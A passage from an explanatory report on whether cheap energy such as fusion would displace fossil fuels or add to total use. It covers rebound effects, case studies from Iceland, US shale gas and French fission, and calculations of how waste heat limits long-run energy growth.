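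The British figures do not fit a constant share of income spent on light. If use per person rose 6,500-fold while the price fell at least 3,000-fold, spending per person rose at most 2.2-fold. Income rose 15-fold, so the share spent on light fell to a seventh of its 1800 level or less. A sevenfold difference is easy to miss in Tsao's data, which span five orders of magnitude, but it matters a great deal for a forecast.

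Recent US data also count against a constant share of GDP. According to US Department of Energy surveys, electricity use for lighting fell from about 700 TWh in 2010 to 640 TWh in 2015, as more efficient lamps spread and the economy grew. At about 10 cents per kWh, the electricity used in 2015 cost roughly 0.35% of GDP, half of Tsao's figure, although this leaves out bulbs and fittings. People in well-lit homes and offices seem to want little more light, even when it is nearly free.

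### Rebound and the Jevons paradox

When a more efficient lamp or engine makes a service cheaper, people use more of it, which cancels part of the expected energy saving. Economists call the lost part the rebound effect. Brockway and Sorrell (2021), in *Why ‘rebound effects’ may cut energy savings in half*, describe it as savings that people "take back". If engineers expect a saving of 100 units and energy use falls by only 40, the rebound is 60%.

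In *The Coal Question* (1865), the English economist William Stanley Jevons argued that Scottish ironmakers used more coal because efficiency had made iron cheap. They had cut the coal they needed per tonne of iron by more than two-thirds, yet their total coal use rose tenfold between 1830 and 1863. Economists now call a rebound above 100%, where efficiency raises energy use, the Jevons paradox. Jevons's example has the same weakness as the lighting data, because railways and shipbuilders would have wanted far more iron anyway.

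A short formula connects efficiency with cheap energy. Suppose people use η% more of a service when its price falls by 1%. If ε is the efficiency of the equipment and P is the price of energy, the service costs P ÷ ε, and energy use is proportional to

ε^(η − 1) × P^(−η).

For small improvements in efficiency, the rebound is equal to η.

| Responsiveness η | Energy use if efficiency doubles | Energy use if the price of energy halves |
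|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −43% | +15% |
| 0.5 | −29% | +41% |
| 1 | No change | +100% |
| 1.5 | +41% | +183% |

Jevons's paradox, in which greater efficiency raises total energy use, occurs only when the price elasticity of demand for energy services (η, expressed as a positive number) is above 1, which seems to be rare in rich countries. But cheaper energy raises energy use at any η above zero, because no efficiency gain offsets the extra demand. If fusion made energy cheaper, it would therefore increase energy use even where better lamps and engines reduce it.

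The formula covers only the direct rebound, such as when a driver with an efficient car drives further. The driver may also spend the savings on a flight, which is an indirect rebound. If many people buy efficient cars, the price of petrol may fall and other people may use more of it. The economy-wide rebound is the sum of these responses.

In *Energy efficiency and economy-wide rebound effects*, Brockway, Sorrell and colleagues (2021) reviewed 33 estimates of rebound, the share of the energy savings expected from efficiency that does not materialise. Of these, 21 came from models of whole economies in which prices adjust until supply meets demand. The modellers typically made energy 5% or 10% more productive and compared the result with a run without the change. The average rebound in these models was 58%. The other 12 studies used methods such as statistical analysis of historical data,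 and their average was 71%. Brockway and colleagues conclude that rebound may cancel more than half of the expected savings.

The estimates behind these averages vary widely. When the modellers varied their assumptions, the rebound ranged from about 12% to more than 200%. One estimate for Scotland was above 100%, while one for the whole of Britain was about 30%, mainly because Scotland exports so much electricity to England and Wales. A statistical study of 40 countries gave −2,716% for Brazil and 636% for Indonesia, figures that Brockway and colleagues call implausible.

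Brockway and colleagues also list weaknesses in the methods. The results depend heavily on how easily firms can replace labour or machinery with energy, and the values modellers use for this have little connection with measured ones. Nearly all the models treat efficiency improvements as free, which exaggerates the rebound if the improvements are expensive. Some methods underestimate the rebound because they count only the extra energy use that comes from economic growth. They give particular weight to a study of actual efficiency policies, which found a rebound of about 50%, and to a statistical study of the United States, which found about 100% after four years.

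Other economists are more sceptical of large rebounds. Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues argued in *Nature* in 2013 that direct responses usually cancel 5% to 30% of savings, and that the total is unlikely to exceed 60%. The evidence is stronger for direct responses, which researchers can observe by following households and drivers. A rebound of around half the savings is plausible, but the modelling is too uncertain to rule out much smaller or larger values.

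Rebound also affects the demand projections discussed earlier. Brockway and colleagues found almost no mention of it in the documentation of four models that climate researchers use for long-run scenarios. If those models leave out much of the rebound, future energy use will be higher than they project, even without fusion.

### Does clean energy replace fossil fuels?

Cheap energy that replaced coal, oil and gas would be good for the climate even if people used more energy in total. In *Do alternative energy sources displace fossil fuels?*, the sociologist York (2012) tested how much non-fossil energy had replaced fossil energy in up to 132 countries between 1960 and 2009. He compared the amounts of each per person in every country and year, holding income constant. A coefficient of −1 would mean that each unit of non-fossil energy replaced one unit of fossil energy, and a coefficient of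 0 would mean that it replaced none.

| What York compared | Coefficient | Non-fossil units needed to displace one fossil unit |
|---|---|---|
| All electricity | −0.079 to −0.089 | 11 to 13 |
| All energy | −0.128 to −0.219 | 4.6 to 7.8 |
| Nuclear electricity | −0.163 to −0.221 | 4.5 to 6.1 |
| Hydroelectricity | −0.086 to −0.099 | 10 to 12 |

Wind, solar and other new renewables showed no displacement of fossil fuels, but they then supplied too little energy for a fair test. The results did not differ significantly between decades or between richer and poorer countries. York argues that expanding clean energy will not reduce fossil fuel use much unless governments also restrict fossil fuels directly, for example with a carbon tax.

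York's method probably understates displacement. A country that is building factories or connecting villages to the grid often adds coal plants and dams at the same time to meet rising demand. Fossil and non-fossil power would then rise together in the statistics, even if each dam replaced a coal plant that would otherwise have been built. York controlled for income and, in some versions, for manufacturing and the growth of cities, but these capture only part of the growth in demand.

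Countries with almost no fossil electricity left are another difficulty. Iceland's clean electricity per person grew enormously over the period, but it had hardly any fossil power to replace. Because York measured everything per person and compared whole nations, cases like this pull his estimate of how much clean power displaces fossil power towards zero.

Data from 2025 offer a simple check on York's coefficient of −0.089. According to the energy think tank Ember's *Global Electricity Review 2026*, low-carbon generation rose by 887 TWh and demand by 849 TWh, so fossil generation fell by 38 TWh. If the coefficient had applied, the new clean power would have displaced only 79 TWh of fossil generation. Without that clean power, fossil generation, and therefore world electricity use, would have risen by only 41 TWh. It is hard to believe that electricity use would have barely grown while the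 world economy grew by 3.1%, so most of the new clean power must have replaced fossil power that would otherwise have been generated.

One year's fall does not establish a trend, though. According to Carbon Brief's *Clean energy pushes fossil-fuel power into reverse for 'first time ever'* (2026), Ember argues that earlier falls came from economic crises and other one-off events, whereas the 2025 fall was structural. China's fossil generation fell by 56 TWh and India's by 52 TWh, together more than the global fall, so generation in the rest of the world rose by about 70 TWh. India also had strong hydropower and unusually weak demand that year, partly because of the weather.

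The IEA expects electricity demand to grow by about 1,000 TWh in 2026, and renewable generation to grow by a little over 8%, or about 860 to 900 TWh. It expects power-station emissions to rise by about 1% that year, partly because expensive gas has pushed some Asian and European countries back to coal. It expects no change in emissions in 2027.

York's pessimism holds up better for energy as a whole. Clean electricity met only about 40% of the growth in total energy demand in 2025, according to the Energy Transitions Commission's *Energy Transition Monitor 2026*. Because fossil power generation did not grow, most of the rest must have come from fuel burned in vehicles, factories and buildings. *Where are Fossil Fuels Displaced by Alternatives?*, a later study than York's that covers 146 nations up to 2021, also found that alternatives only partly displaced fossil fuels worldwide. Cheap clean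 electricity can replace fossil power on the grid quite quickly, but it cannot replace petrol until drivers buy electric cars.

### Iceland: cheap power that attracted new industry

Iceland has large rivers, volcanic heat, fewer than 400,000 people and no power cable to another country. Its cheap energy replaced oil for heating buildings and created a new demand for electricity from aluminium smelters.

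Around 1970, oil heated about half of Icelandic homes. After the 1973 oil crisis, the government lent towns money to drill for hot water, and geothermal heat now warms about nine in ten homes. People may keep their houses a little warmer than they otherwise would, but most of the new heat replaced oil.

In Iceland, electricity mostly added to existing energy use. Because the country had few people and no export cable, it could sell large amounts of power only to industries that would move there. Making a tonne of aluminium takes about 14 MWh of electricity, so smelting companies look for places where power is cheap. The first smelter opened near Reykjavik in 1969, and the state power company, Landsvirkjun, built a large hydroelectric station to supply it.

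The largest project was the Kárahnjúkar dam in the eastern highlands, which supplies 690 MW to a smelter that the American company Alcoa opened in 2007. The smelter can make about 346,000 tonnes of aluminium a year, which takes some 4.8 TWh. Another smelter expanded around the same time, and Iceland's electricity generation rose from about 8.7 TWh in 2005 to 16.8 TWh in 2009. That averaged about 6 kW per person, the highest in the world, though the smelters used most of it.

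The dam divided the country. Its reservoir flooded about 57 square kilometres of highland where reindeer calved and geese nested. In 2001 the national planning agency rejected the project because of the environmental damage, but the environment minister overruled it a few months later. In 2006 thousands marched through Reykjavik against the dam. Supporters argued that the smelter would bring jobs to a declining region, and that the world would otherwise make the same aluminium with coal power.

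The supporters' second argument has some force. Making the smelter's output with coal-fired electricity would emit roughly 4 to 5 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, about as much as Iceland's total emissions from fuel and industry. But counting this as a saving assumes that each Icelandic tonne replaced a tonne made elsewhere, and extra supply lowers the world price a little, so people buy more aluminium. Iceland's own emissions also rose, because smelting consumes carbon electrodes and releases about 1.6 tonnes of carbon dioxide for each tonne of metal.

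The main weakness of Iceland as an experiment is that the low price did not come first. Landsvirkjun built the dam for a particular buyer and agreed the price with it, so the case shows what happens when a government sets out to attract heavy industry. Cheap power was also limited. In December 2021, low reservoirs forced Landsvirkjun to cut deliveries to smelters and data centres, and it turned away new cryptocurrency miners.

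### American shale gas: a cheap fuel that displaced a dirtier one

In the 2000s American companies extracted gas from shale by combining horizontal drilling with hydraulic fracturing, which cracks the rock with high-pressure fluid. The benchmark wholesale gas price fell from an average of almost $9 per million British thermal units in 2008 to less than $3 in 2012.

The recession of 2008 and 2009 also cut demand for gas, so shale caused only part of the fall in price. Catherine Hausman and Ryan Kellogg (2015) separated the two effects by estimating how supply and demand each respond to price. They found that shale lowered the price by $3.45 per thousand cubic feet (about a million BTU) between 2007 and 2013. They put the country's gain at about $48 billion a year, or 0.3% of GDP, after subtracting producers' losses but not environmental damage. Growth theory predicts a gain of about this size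 from energy's small share of costs.

Cheap gas transformed power generation, as EIA figures show.

| US electricity (TWh) | 2008 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | about 1,990 | about 650 |
| Gas | about 880 | about 1,860 |
| Wind and solar | about 60 | about 670 |
| Total from all sources | about 4,120 | about 4,300 |

Electricity generation from coal fell by some 1,300 TWh, while gas generation rose by almost 1,000 TWh and wind and solar by about 600 TWh. Coglianese, Gerarden and Stock (2020) attributed 92% of the decline in American coal production between 2008 and 2016 to cheaper gas and 6% to environmental rules. A gas plant emits about half as much carbon dioxide per kWh as a coal plant, though leaks of methane, a strong greenhouse gas, reduce the advantage.

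The switch was quick because the gas plants already existed. Power companies had built a large fleet of efficient ones around 2000, and many sat idle much of the time when gas was expensive. When gas became cheap, operators ran them more and ran coal plants less. Total electricity demand was nearly flat, so the extra gas power had to replace power from other sources. Operators could also switch back, and when gas prices rose in 2021, coal generation rose by about 16%.

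Cheap gas also added to energy use. Americans burned about 40% more gas in 2024 than in 2008, and power stations account for about two-thirds of the increase. Chemical companies built plants on the Gulf Coast to turn ethane, which comes up with the gas, into plastics. Producers began to export liquefied gas, and by 2023 the United States was the world's largest exporter. Some of the displaced coal went abroad. Between 2008 and 2012, American coal exports rose by about a fifth as much as domestic coal use fell. Low gas prices also displaced some clean power by contributing to the early closure of several nuclear reactors. Even so, total American energy use was no higher in 2024 than in 2008.

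### Fission and "too cheap to meter"

The best-known promise of unlimited energy came from Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission. In September 1954 he told an audience of science writers that their children would enjoy "electrical energy too cheap to meter". His listeners took him to mean fission, but some historians think he meant the government's secret fusion research.

The price of American household electricity fell before fission arrived and stopped falling afterwards. In today's money, it dropped from around 32 cents per kWh in the mid-1950s to about 18 cents in 1970. Most of the drop came from larger and more efficient conventional power stations, since reactors still supplied less than 2% of electricity in 1970. Reactors now supply almost a fifth, and households paid about 17 cents in 2025.

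This comparison does not show that reactors kept prices up, since the oil crises and tighter pollution rules also raised costs. Reactors did not lower prices partly because they became much more expensive to build. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016) found that American reactors under construction during the 1979 Three Mile Island accident cost between about $1,800 and $11,000 per kW in 2010 dollars, far more than the first commercial plants. Even if reactors had generated electricity for free, customers would still have paid for power lines, billing and maintenance.

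Fission replaced fossil fuels on a large scale in France, where the government decided after the 1973 oil crisis to build reactors as fast as it could. Fossil-fired stations made about two-thirds of French electricity in 1973 and only about a tenth in 1990, even though total electricity use had roughly doubled. The reactors were not especially cheap, and Arnulf Grubler found in 2010 that later ones cost more per kilowatt than earlier ones. The state built them to replace imported oil, and it owned the company that ran them.

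### When cheap energy replaces and when it adds

The cases differ mainly in whether people already had as much of the energy service as they wanted, and whether new buyers could move to where energy was cheap.

| Case | Demand for the service | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Light in Britain after 1800 | Far from satisfied | Added to use |
| Heating in Iceland | Nearly fixed | Replaced oil |
| Power for smelters in Iceland | New buyers moved in | Added to use |
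| Shale gas in US power stations | Nearly flat | Replaced coal |
| Shale gas for export and plastics | New buyers at home and abroad | Added to use |
| Fission in France | Growing fast | Replaced oil and coal, and supplied growth |

Cheap energy mostly replaced other sources where total demand was flat and the equipment to use it either already existed or was paid for by the government. It mostly increased total energy use where people still lacked enough of the service it provided, or where it could be sold elsewhere in the form of a product such as aluminium or liquefied gas. France was an exception, because its demand was growing quickly but the state built reactors fast enough to cover the growth and replace older plants.

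Cheap fusion electricity in Europe or the United States would probably meet conditions like those that favoured gas, but only if demand stayed nearly flat, and data centres are already raising it. Fusion would also need new plants, whereas the United States already had gas plants with spare capacity. In India or Africa, where people still use little electricity, most fusion power would probably add to total supply rather than replace other sources.

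The French case also suggests how fast fusion would have to grow to replace fossil fuels on its own. World electricity demand grew by 849 TWh in 2025, equivalent to an average output of about 97 GW. A plant of the size Ward and colleagues describe would generate about 0.4 GW. At that rate of growth, builders would have to finish more than 240 such plants a year before fusion alone began to replace any fossil generation.

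## How much heat the Earth can take

Each of those plants would also warm the planet a little. A fusion plant releases energy that would otherwise stay in atomic nuclei. The part that the turbine cannot convert to electricity warms the plant's surroundings at once, and the electricity becomes heat when customers use it. Lamplight warms the walls that absorb it, and a moving train warms its brakes and the air. A negligible amount of energy escapes, such as lamplight that shines into space.

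The Earth can lose waste heat only by radiating it into space, and it radiates more only when it is warmer. Waste heat therefore raises the temperature even if fuel is free and nobody emits carbon dioxide.

### The energy balance

At the Earth's distance from the Sun, each square metre that faces the Sun directly receives S = 1,360 watts. The globe has four times the area of the disc that catches this light, so the average over its surface is 340 watts per square metre. The Earth reflects a fraction A of this, about 30%, and absorbs the other 238 watts. To keep a steady temperature, it must radiate the same amount.

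Balbi and Lingam (2025), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, add waste heat to this balance. If people release Q watts per square metre, averaged over the globe, then

S(1 − A)/4 + Q = τσT⁴.

T is the surface temperature in kelvins, which are the same size as degrees Celsius but start from absolute zero. The constant σ relates temperature to radiated power, and τ allows for the greenhouse effect, which stops some of the radiation from escaping. Comparing the balance with and without waste heat eliminates both σ and τ, leaving the warming as

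ΔT = T₀ × [(1 + 4Q ÷ ((1 − A)S))^(1/4) − 1],

where T₀ is today's average temperature, 288 kelvins or 15°C. For small amounts of heat, this is close to T₀Q ÷ ((1 − A)S), or about 0.3°C for each watt per square metre.

Present energy use releases about 0.04 watts of heat per square metre of the Earth's surface, which causes about 0.01°C of warming. The greenhouse gases people have added to the air have a warming effect of about 2.7 watts per square metre, nearly 70 times as much. Warming the planet by 1°C would take about 3.3 watts per square metre, or 1,700 TW, about 80 times present use. Energy use would reach that level in about 220 years if it grew by 2% a year, and in about 440 years at 1%.

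| Warming from waste heat | Energy use | Years at 1% growth | Years at 2% growth | Years at 3% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1°C | 1,700 TW | 440 | 220 | 150 |
| 3°C | 5,100 TW | 550 | 280 | 190 |
| 6°C | 10,400 TW | 630 | 310 | 210 |
| 12°C | 21,500 TW | 700 | 350 | 240 |
| 42°C | 88,000 TW | 840 | 420 | 280 |

Balbi and Lingam chose 6°C as a danger level because ecological models suggest that rapid warming of that size could cause a global collapse of biodiversity. At about 12°C, heat stress would make large parts of the world uninhabitable for people. At 42°C, the planet would start to lose its water to space. At 2% growth, the last row comes only 200 years after the first.

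### Why the real warming would be larger

The formula leaves out changes in clouds, ice and water vapour. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which is itself a greenhouse gas, and melting ice uncovers darker land and sea. Climate scientists' central estimate is that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would add about 3.9 watts per square metre and eventually warm the planet by about 3°C. If waste heat has the same effect per watt, it causes about 2.5 times as much warming as the formula gives. Energy use of about 670 TW would then warm the planet by 1°C, and the world would reach that level of use in about 175 years at 2% annual growth or 350 years at 1%.

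*Integrating anthropogenic heat flux with global climate models* (Flanner, 2009) added waste heat to a climate model, placing each country's energy use where its people live and releasing the heat into the lowest layer of air. Waste heat at the 2005 level, or at the level projected for 2040, caused no significant continental-scale warming. In the scenario for 2100, energy use had grown by about 2% a year to roughly 100 TW, a global average of 0.19 watts per square metre, and continental areas warmed by 0.4 to 0.9°C.

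The formula gives 0.06°C for that global average. Part of the gap arises because people release heat unevenly. In the 2100 scenario, the continental United States and western Europe receive about 1.2 watts per square metre, for which the formula gives 0.36°C. The simulated warming there was 0.44 to 0.54°C. Balbi and Lingam call this good agreement, but the formula probably understates the feedbacks, because these regions warmed more than it predicts even though winds carry much of their heat elsewhere. The Netherlands already releases 4.2 watts per square metre, more than the global figure for 1°C, but this heat has not warmed it by nearly that much. The simulated warming is small compared with natural variations in climate, so it gives only a rough measure of the feedbacks.

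Feedbacks matter more as the heat increases. *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth* (Abbot and Malani, 2025) cites climate models in which 10% to 21% more sunlight causes a runaway greenhouse, where the oceans evaporate and the planet becomes uninhabitable. That is 24 to 50 watts per square metre of extra absorbed sunlight, or 12,000 to 26,000 TW of waste heat if waste heat has the same effect as sunlight. The simple formula gives only 7 to 14°C of warming for the same heat, so the later rows of the table greatly understate the warming.

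But feedbacks change the dates little. At 2% growth, energy use rises 2.5-fold in about 46 years, so a 2.5-fold error in the warming shifts the date by the same amount.

### Room for ten billion people

If ten billion people each used 10 kW, a little above the American average, the world would use 100 TW, five times as much as now. The waste heat would warm the planet by about 0.06°C by the formula, or 0.15°C with feedbacks. Greenhouse gases have already caused far more warming than that.

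The total heat is about the same as in Flanner's 2100 scenario. Some places, such as dense cities, would warm more than their surroundings, as they do already, but more equal energy use would spread the heat more widely than today.

The total heat also depends on how people get their energy. If the 10 kW were all electricity from fusion plants that are 40% efficient, the plants would generate 250 TW of heat, and the warming would be about 0.15°C, or 0.4°C with feedbacks. Vernon and Dourado's "superabundance" of 40 kW per person would mean 400 TW for ten billion people, and about 0.6°C with feedbacks. That much warming would be harmful, but a world that has built so much clean power might well accept it.

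### Fusion compared with solar panels

A fusion plant adds all the heat it produces to the Earth's heat balance, as a coal or fission plant does. Wind turbines and dams add no net heat, because the moving air and water would have turned their energy into heat anyway. Solar panels use sunlight that has already reached the Earth, so they add heat only by absorbing light that the ground would have reflected.

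Balbi and Lingam calculate that perfectly black solar panels would add at most 30% as much heat as a fuel-burning source of the same power. But they count all the sunlight a panel absorbs as useful power, whereas a typical panel turns only about a fifth of it into electricity. If a panel reflects 5% of the light and the ground it covers reflected a fraction R, the panel adds (R − 0.05) ÷ 0.2 units of heat for each unit of electricity.

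| Source | Heat added per unit of electricity |
|---|---|
| Fusion plant, 40% efficient | 2.5 |
| Solar panels on bright desert (R = 0.35) | 1.5 |
| Solar panels on grassland (R = 0.2) | 0.75 |
| Solar panels on a dark roof (R = 0.1) | 0.25 |

Solar power's heat advantage over fusion is less than twofold on a bright desert but tenfold on a dark roof. A tenfold advantage allows about 116 more years of energy growth at 2% a year before reaching the same heat limit. Better panels would increase the advantage, since a panel that converts 40% of the light adds half as much heat per unit of electricity as one that converts 20%.

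Solar power is limited by the space it needs. Mullan and Haqq-Misra (2019), in *Population Growth, Energy Use*, estimate that if energy use kept growing by 2% a year, waste heat would cause 12°C of warming by around 2370 with fuel-burning sources and by around 2430 with perfectly black solar collectors. By 2430, the collectors would cover about 40% of the planet.

Collecting sunlight in space and beaming it down would add heat to the Earth, because that light would otherwise have missed it. Chaisson (2014), in *Practical Applications of Cosmology to Human Society*, calculates that beaming down energy equal to 4% of the sunlight the Earth already absorbs would warm it by 3°C.

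### Early warnings and what they got wrong

The Soviet climatologist Mikhail Budyko raised the problem in the 1960s. In 1969 he wrote that if energy use kept growing at the same rate, the heat it produced would be comparable with the heat from the Sun in less than 200 years.

In 1975 Sebastian von Hoerner, a German astrophysicist who worked on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, estimated that 2,100 TW would warm the Earth by 1°C, close to the 1,700 TW that the formula gives. He assumed that energy use would grow by 7% a year, which was typical of Western economies during the post-war boom, and concluded that the world would reach this limit around 2050. Energy use has since grown by only about 2% a year, and at that rate his limit would be more than two centuries away. He also missed the more urgent problem of greenhouse gases.

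The American physicist Tom Murphy revived the argument in 2011 on his blog, Do the Math. He assumes 2.3% annual growth in energy use because that makes it rise tenfold every century. In *Limits to economic growth*, Murphy (2022) finds that the Earth's surface would then reach the boiling point of water in just over 400 years. Fusion would not help, because after about 1,400 years the world's power plants would have to match the Sun's entire output. Because the Earth's surface is much smaller than the Sun's, it would have to be hotter to radiate that much.

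Murphy says that none of this is a prediction. He wants to show that growth in energy use has to stop, and there is little dispute about that. The economist Noah Smith, replying to Murphy on Noahpinion, agrees with that part of his argument.

Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, argue that the date could be much closer. By their formula, waste heat would bring the Earth's surface to 100°C if energy use reached about 22,000 times its present level. This would take 333 years at 3% growth but only 67 years at 15%, the recent growth rate of electricity demand from data centres.

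The 67-year figure applies the growth rate of data centres to all the energy the world uses. Data centres use only about 0.05 TW, and if their demand alone grew by 15% a year, it would take about 107 years to reach the same point. This is only 40 years longer, so the argument depends on whether anything could grow by 15% a year for a century.

The pace of construction would almost certainly stop such growth before heat did. At 1,700 TW of energy use, 15% annual growth would require 255 TW of new heat sources in one year. That is 255,000 fusion plants of the size Ward and colleagues describe, compared with about 900 a year at the peak of the rapid expansion they describe. Even 2% growth would require 34,000 new plants that year.

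Nachtrieb and Smith list factors that could slow AI down, including higher electricity prices, more efficient chips and a shortage of human writing to train on. They also run a simulation in which the world uses up the deuterium in the oceans by 2200, although by their formula the Earth would have become uninhabitable decades earlier. Smith works for the rocket company Blue Origin, which could profit if data centres moved into orbit.

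### The Kardashev scale

Writers on the very long run often rank civilisations by a scale that the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed in 1964. He was looking for signals from other worlds and wanted to know how powerful their transmitters might be. A Type I civilisation uses about as much power as a planet has available, a Type II civilisation as much as its star produces, and a Type III civilisation as much as a whole galaxy. A later formula gives a rating for any power P in watts:

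K = log₁₀(P ÷ 10⁶) ÷ 10.

Type I is then 10,000 TW, and each further type is ten billion times larger than the one before. The world today rates about 0.73. Kardashev assumed growth of 1% a year, which would bring humanity to Type II in about 3,200 years.

The heat limit makes even Type I hard to reach on Earth by burning fuel. At 10,000 TW, the simple formula gives almost 6°C of warming, and feedbacks would add much more. Balbi and Lingam estimate that an Earth-like planet can reach a rating of about 0.85 to 0.9 at most while staying habitable. But those ratings correspond to only 320 to 1,000 TW, which would warm the planet by 0.2 to 0.6°C under their own formula. Their equation for the maximum rating seems to give a value slightly above 1.

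It's also far from certain that a civilisation would keep climbing the scale. *Projections of Earth's technosphere* (Haqq-Misra and colleagues, 2025) compares ten imagined futures for humanity in 1,000 years' time. Only one exceeds Type I, and in it people or their machines have spread across the solar system. The one that uses the least energy needs about 1 TW, a twentieth of what we use now. The researchers checked these stories for consistency, but they are little evidence of which future is likely.

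### From a limit on heat to a limit on output

In *Energy Limits to the Gross Domestic Product on Earth*, Hein and Rudelle (2020) ask how large the world economy could grow before reaching these limits. They fitted a curve to data from 1960 to 2015 and found that output is proportional to energy use raised to the power 1.48, so energy use rises by about 0.7% when output rises by 1%. This matches the elasticity that Csereklyei and colleagues found by comparing countries. Hein and Rudelle then assumed that growth would stop once total warming reached 7°C.

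The four scenarios differ in how much of the 7°C is taken up by greenhouse warming, and in whether the world gets large new energy sources such as fusion or solar satellites. Without new sources, all energy comes from renewables, which competition for land limits to an average of 23 TW or 114 TW, depending on the scenario.

| Greenhouse warming | New energy sources | Largest output, compared with 2017 | Years to reach it at 1% growth | Years at 2% growth |
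|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5°C | No | 1.3 times | 25 | 13 |
| 2°C | No | 14 times | 267 | 134 |
| 5°C | Yes | 1,784 times | 752 | 378 |
| 2°C | Yes | 7,003 times | 890 | 447 |

Land sets the limit in the first two rows, and fusion would remove that limit. With 2°C of greenhouse warming, fusion would allow the economy to grow for about three more centuries at 2% a year. But the land limit may be too strict. Even 114 TW is less than a thousandth of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, and people could put more panels in deserts or at sea if they needed the power badly enough.

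Greenhouse gases emitted now reduce how much fusion power can be used later. If the economy could withstand at most 5°C of total warming, and greenhouse gases had already caused that much, there would be no room for waste heat from fusion.

Hein and Rudelle use a warming model without feedbacks. If each watt of heat caused as much warming as a watt of greenhouse gas forcing, their highest cap on the size of the economy would fall from 7,000 times the 2017 level to about 2,100 times, and the economy would reach it in about 390 years instead of 447.

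The main weakness is that the curve extends 55 years of data over several centuries. At 7,000 times the output of 2017, ten billion people would have an average income of about $56 million a year. Each would use energy at a rate of about 770 kW, roughly 85 times the present American level. Nobody knows what people that rich would want, or whether supplying it would take that much energy.

### If growth slows

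Constant growth is the least plausible assumption in these calculations. World population will probably peak this century, and energy scenarios for 2050 show much slower growth than in the past. In the middle one of the fourteen scenarios that Raimi and colleagues compare, energy use grows by less than 0.4% a year. At that rate, waste heat would take about 1,200 years to cause 1°C of warming. Mullan and Haqq-Misra also modelled energy use that levels off at 63 TW, which stays far below the limit.

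Abbot and Malani split the growth in energy use into three parts. Between 1965 and 2020, population grew by 1.54% a year and income per person by 1.73%, while output per unit of energy improved by 1.2%. Energy use therefore grew by about 2.07% a year. If population stopped growing and the other rates stayed the same, energy use would grow by only 0.53% a year. By their estimate, a runaway greenhouse would then be 1,500 to 2,000 years away instead of about 300, though their formula gives closer to 1,400. If income growth also slowed to 1.2% a year, energy use would stop growing.

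They also built a model in which larger populations produce more inventions. Depending on which plausible assumptions the model uses, the heat limit arrives within a few hundred years or never. With a range that wide, there is little basis for giving a confident date. Fusion could change the result, because all these rates come from a world where energy was never very cheap.

### If output decouples from energy

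Once energy use stops growing, the economy can grow only as fast as people find ways to get more output from each unit of energy. Curtis and Lugauer (2025), in *Waste-Heat and Economic Growth in the Very Long Run*, reach this result in a growth model where higher temperatures damage production. If the heat released per unit of output falls by 0.4% a year, long-run growth settles at 0.4%. Their timing of the warming is less useful. In their model, waste heat warms the planet by 1 to 2°C by 2100, but the energy balance gives only about 0.04°C with the 1.5% annual growth in energy use they assume.

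Murphy argues that efficiency improvements must end. Electric motors are already 80% to 90% efficient, and the best white LEDs are within a factor of three of the physical limit. Once these improvements end, growth would have to come from services that use almost no energy or materials. Suppose that half of the economy depends on physical resources when energy use stops growing, and that the economy then grows tenfold each century. The physical half would shrink to 5% of the economy after 100 years and 0.5% after 200. Food and energy would cost so little compared with incomes that one person could buy the entire supply and raise the price. Murphy thinks their price would stop falling well before then, and that economic growth would stop with it.

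Sweden's history gives some reason to doubt Murphy's argument. In Stern and Kander's figures, the value of the country's energy fell about ninefold relative to GDP over two centuries, and nobody cornered the supply. But Sweden's energy supply was growing quickly, whereas Murphy assumes a fixed one. His argument against endless growth is convincing, but we can't infer from it whether growth would stop after one century or ten.

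### Dimming the Sun

People could offset waste heat by reflecting some sunlight with fine particles in the upper atmosphere or mirrors in space. Blocking 2% of sunlight would offset about 2,400 TW of waste heat. If people accepted 1°C of warming, they could then use 4,100 TW instead of 1,700 TW, enough for about 45 more years of 2% annual growth in energy use. Hein and Rudelle cite an estimate that mirrors to block that much light would weigh around ten million tonnes.

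Blocking more light brings less and less benefit. Waste heat would be more than twice the sunlight the Earth absorbs by the time it brought the planet to Murphy's boiling point. Blocking all the sunlight would delay that point by only about 17 years at 2.3% growth, and it would kill every plant that depends on sunlight.

Small amounts of dimming are more practical but still risky. Particles fall out of the air within a year or two, so someone would have to keep replacing them, and stopping suddenly would bring the warming back quickly. Dimming would also take light from crops and solar panels, so it makes sense only if the fusion energy is worth more than the lost light.

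### Moving industry into space

Energy that people use away from the Earth doesn't warm it. Abbot and Malani point out that moving industry into space could avoid the limit even if everyone stayed on Earth. The products could be physical goods or information, like the satellite services that companies already sell to people on the ground.

AI data centres are an obvious candidate for moving into space, because they take in electricity and send out data. Nachtrieb and Smith report that SpaceX has applied for permission to launch a constellation of them. *Competition for Survival and the Law of Maximum Entropy Production* (2026) also proposes them as a way to shed heat directly into space.

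Cooling is hard in space because there is no air or water to carry heat away. A radiator panel at 27°C gives off about 830 watts per square metre of panel, counting both sides. Radiating 1 TW would therefore take at least 1,200 square kilometres of panels, more than the area of Hong Kong. Hotter radiators could be much smaller, but computer chips have to stay fairly cool.

The space economy would also have to grow very large. Hein and Rudelle calculate that if the economy on Earth had reached its limit and total output kept growing by 1% a year, the space economy would overtake Earth's in 70 years. They cite one plan for large-scale industry in space that would need investment equal to 30% of world output in 2000.

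Fusion might play little part in supplying power in space, because solar panels in a suitable orbit would be in sunlight almost all the time and would already supply firm power.

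## Whether abundant energy would relieve or increase pressure on nature

Most of the damage people do to nature comes from what they do with energy, such as ploughing land, felling trees and digging mines. Scientists and environmentalists have argued for more than fifty years about whether abundant clean energy would reduce this damage or add to it. Some expect people to use the energy in place of land, fresh water and rich ores, while others expect them to clear, dig and build more with it.

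### Energy in place of land, water and ores

The argument that abundant energy would relieve pressure on nature comes mainly from Alvin Weinberg, the physicist who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a nuclear research centre in Tennessee. In *Energy as an ultimate raw material*, Weinberg (1959) imagined a world that had used up its fossil fuels and good ores and had to live on seawater, ordinary rock, air and sunlight. He thought seven billion people could live this way in reasonable comfort on 63 TW, or 9 kW each, about what an American uses now. They would drink desalinated water, refine metals with electricity and make liquid fuel from limestone and water.

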